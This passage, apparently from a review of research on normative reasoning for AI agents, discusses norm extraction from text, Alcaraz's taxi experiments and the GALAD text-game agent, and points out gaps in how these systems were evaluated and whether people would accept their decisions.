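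Other methods extract norms from text, using words such as "must" and "may not" as clues. One program, Norms Miner, searched software developers' bug reports for norms. It missed about a quarter of them (recall 0.74), and about a quarter of what it labelled as norms were something else (precision 0.73). Errors at this rate would matter a good deal in a normative system, since a single missing permission can turn an exception into a violation. Contracts and statutes have a more regular structure than bug reports, but the work on statutes that Alcaraz describes has produced only preliminary results.

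Alcaraz suggests using large language models to turn images or text into facts to which norms can apply, to organise arguments for and against a norm, and to conduct the discussion between stakeholders. His taxi experiments did not use language models for any of these tasks. He also describes GALAD, an agent that Prithviraj Ammanabrolu and colleagues developed for text-based games. GALAD uses a specially trained language model to restrict its actions to socially beneficial ones, and it reduced harmful behaviour by 25% compared with earlier methods. But its standards come from the language model, so a stakeholder who disagreed with one of its decisions would have no explicit norm to challenge.

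Alcaraz evaluated the parts of his system separately. He did not train a taxi on reasons that ARIA had extracted, so the effect of extraction errors on an agent's behaviour remains unmeasured. No real taxi company or police force supplied arguments for his taxi experiments, and nobody asked stakeholders such as passengers or pedestrians whether they would accept the decisions. Steen likewise did not ask either court in the case study whether the nine norms represented its position fairly.

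Accurate extraction would not guarantee that people accept the decisions, because most of the data record how people treat one another. Alcaraz cites a study that found that people expect humans and machines to meet different moral standards. A program could learn exactly when people excuse a human taxi driver for stopping on the road, and its users might still object when a driverless taxi did the same.
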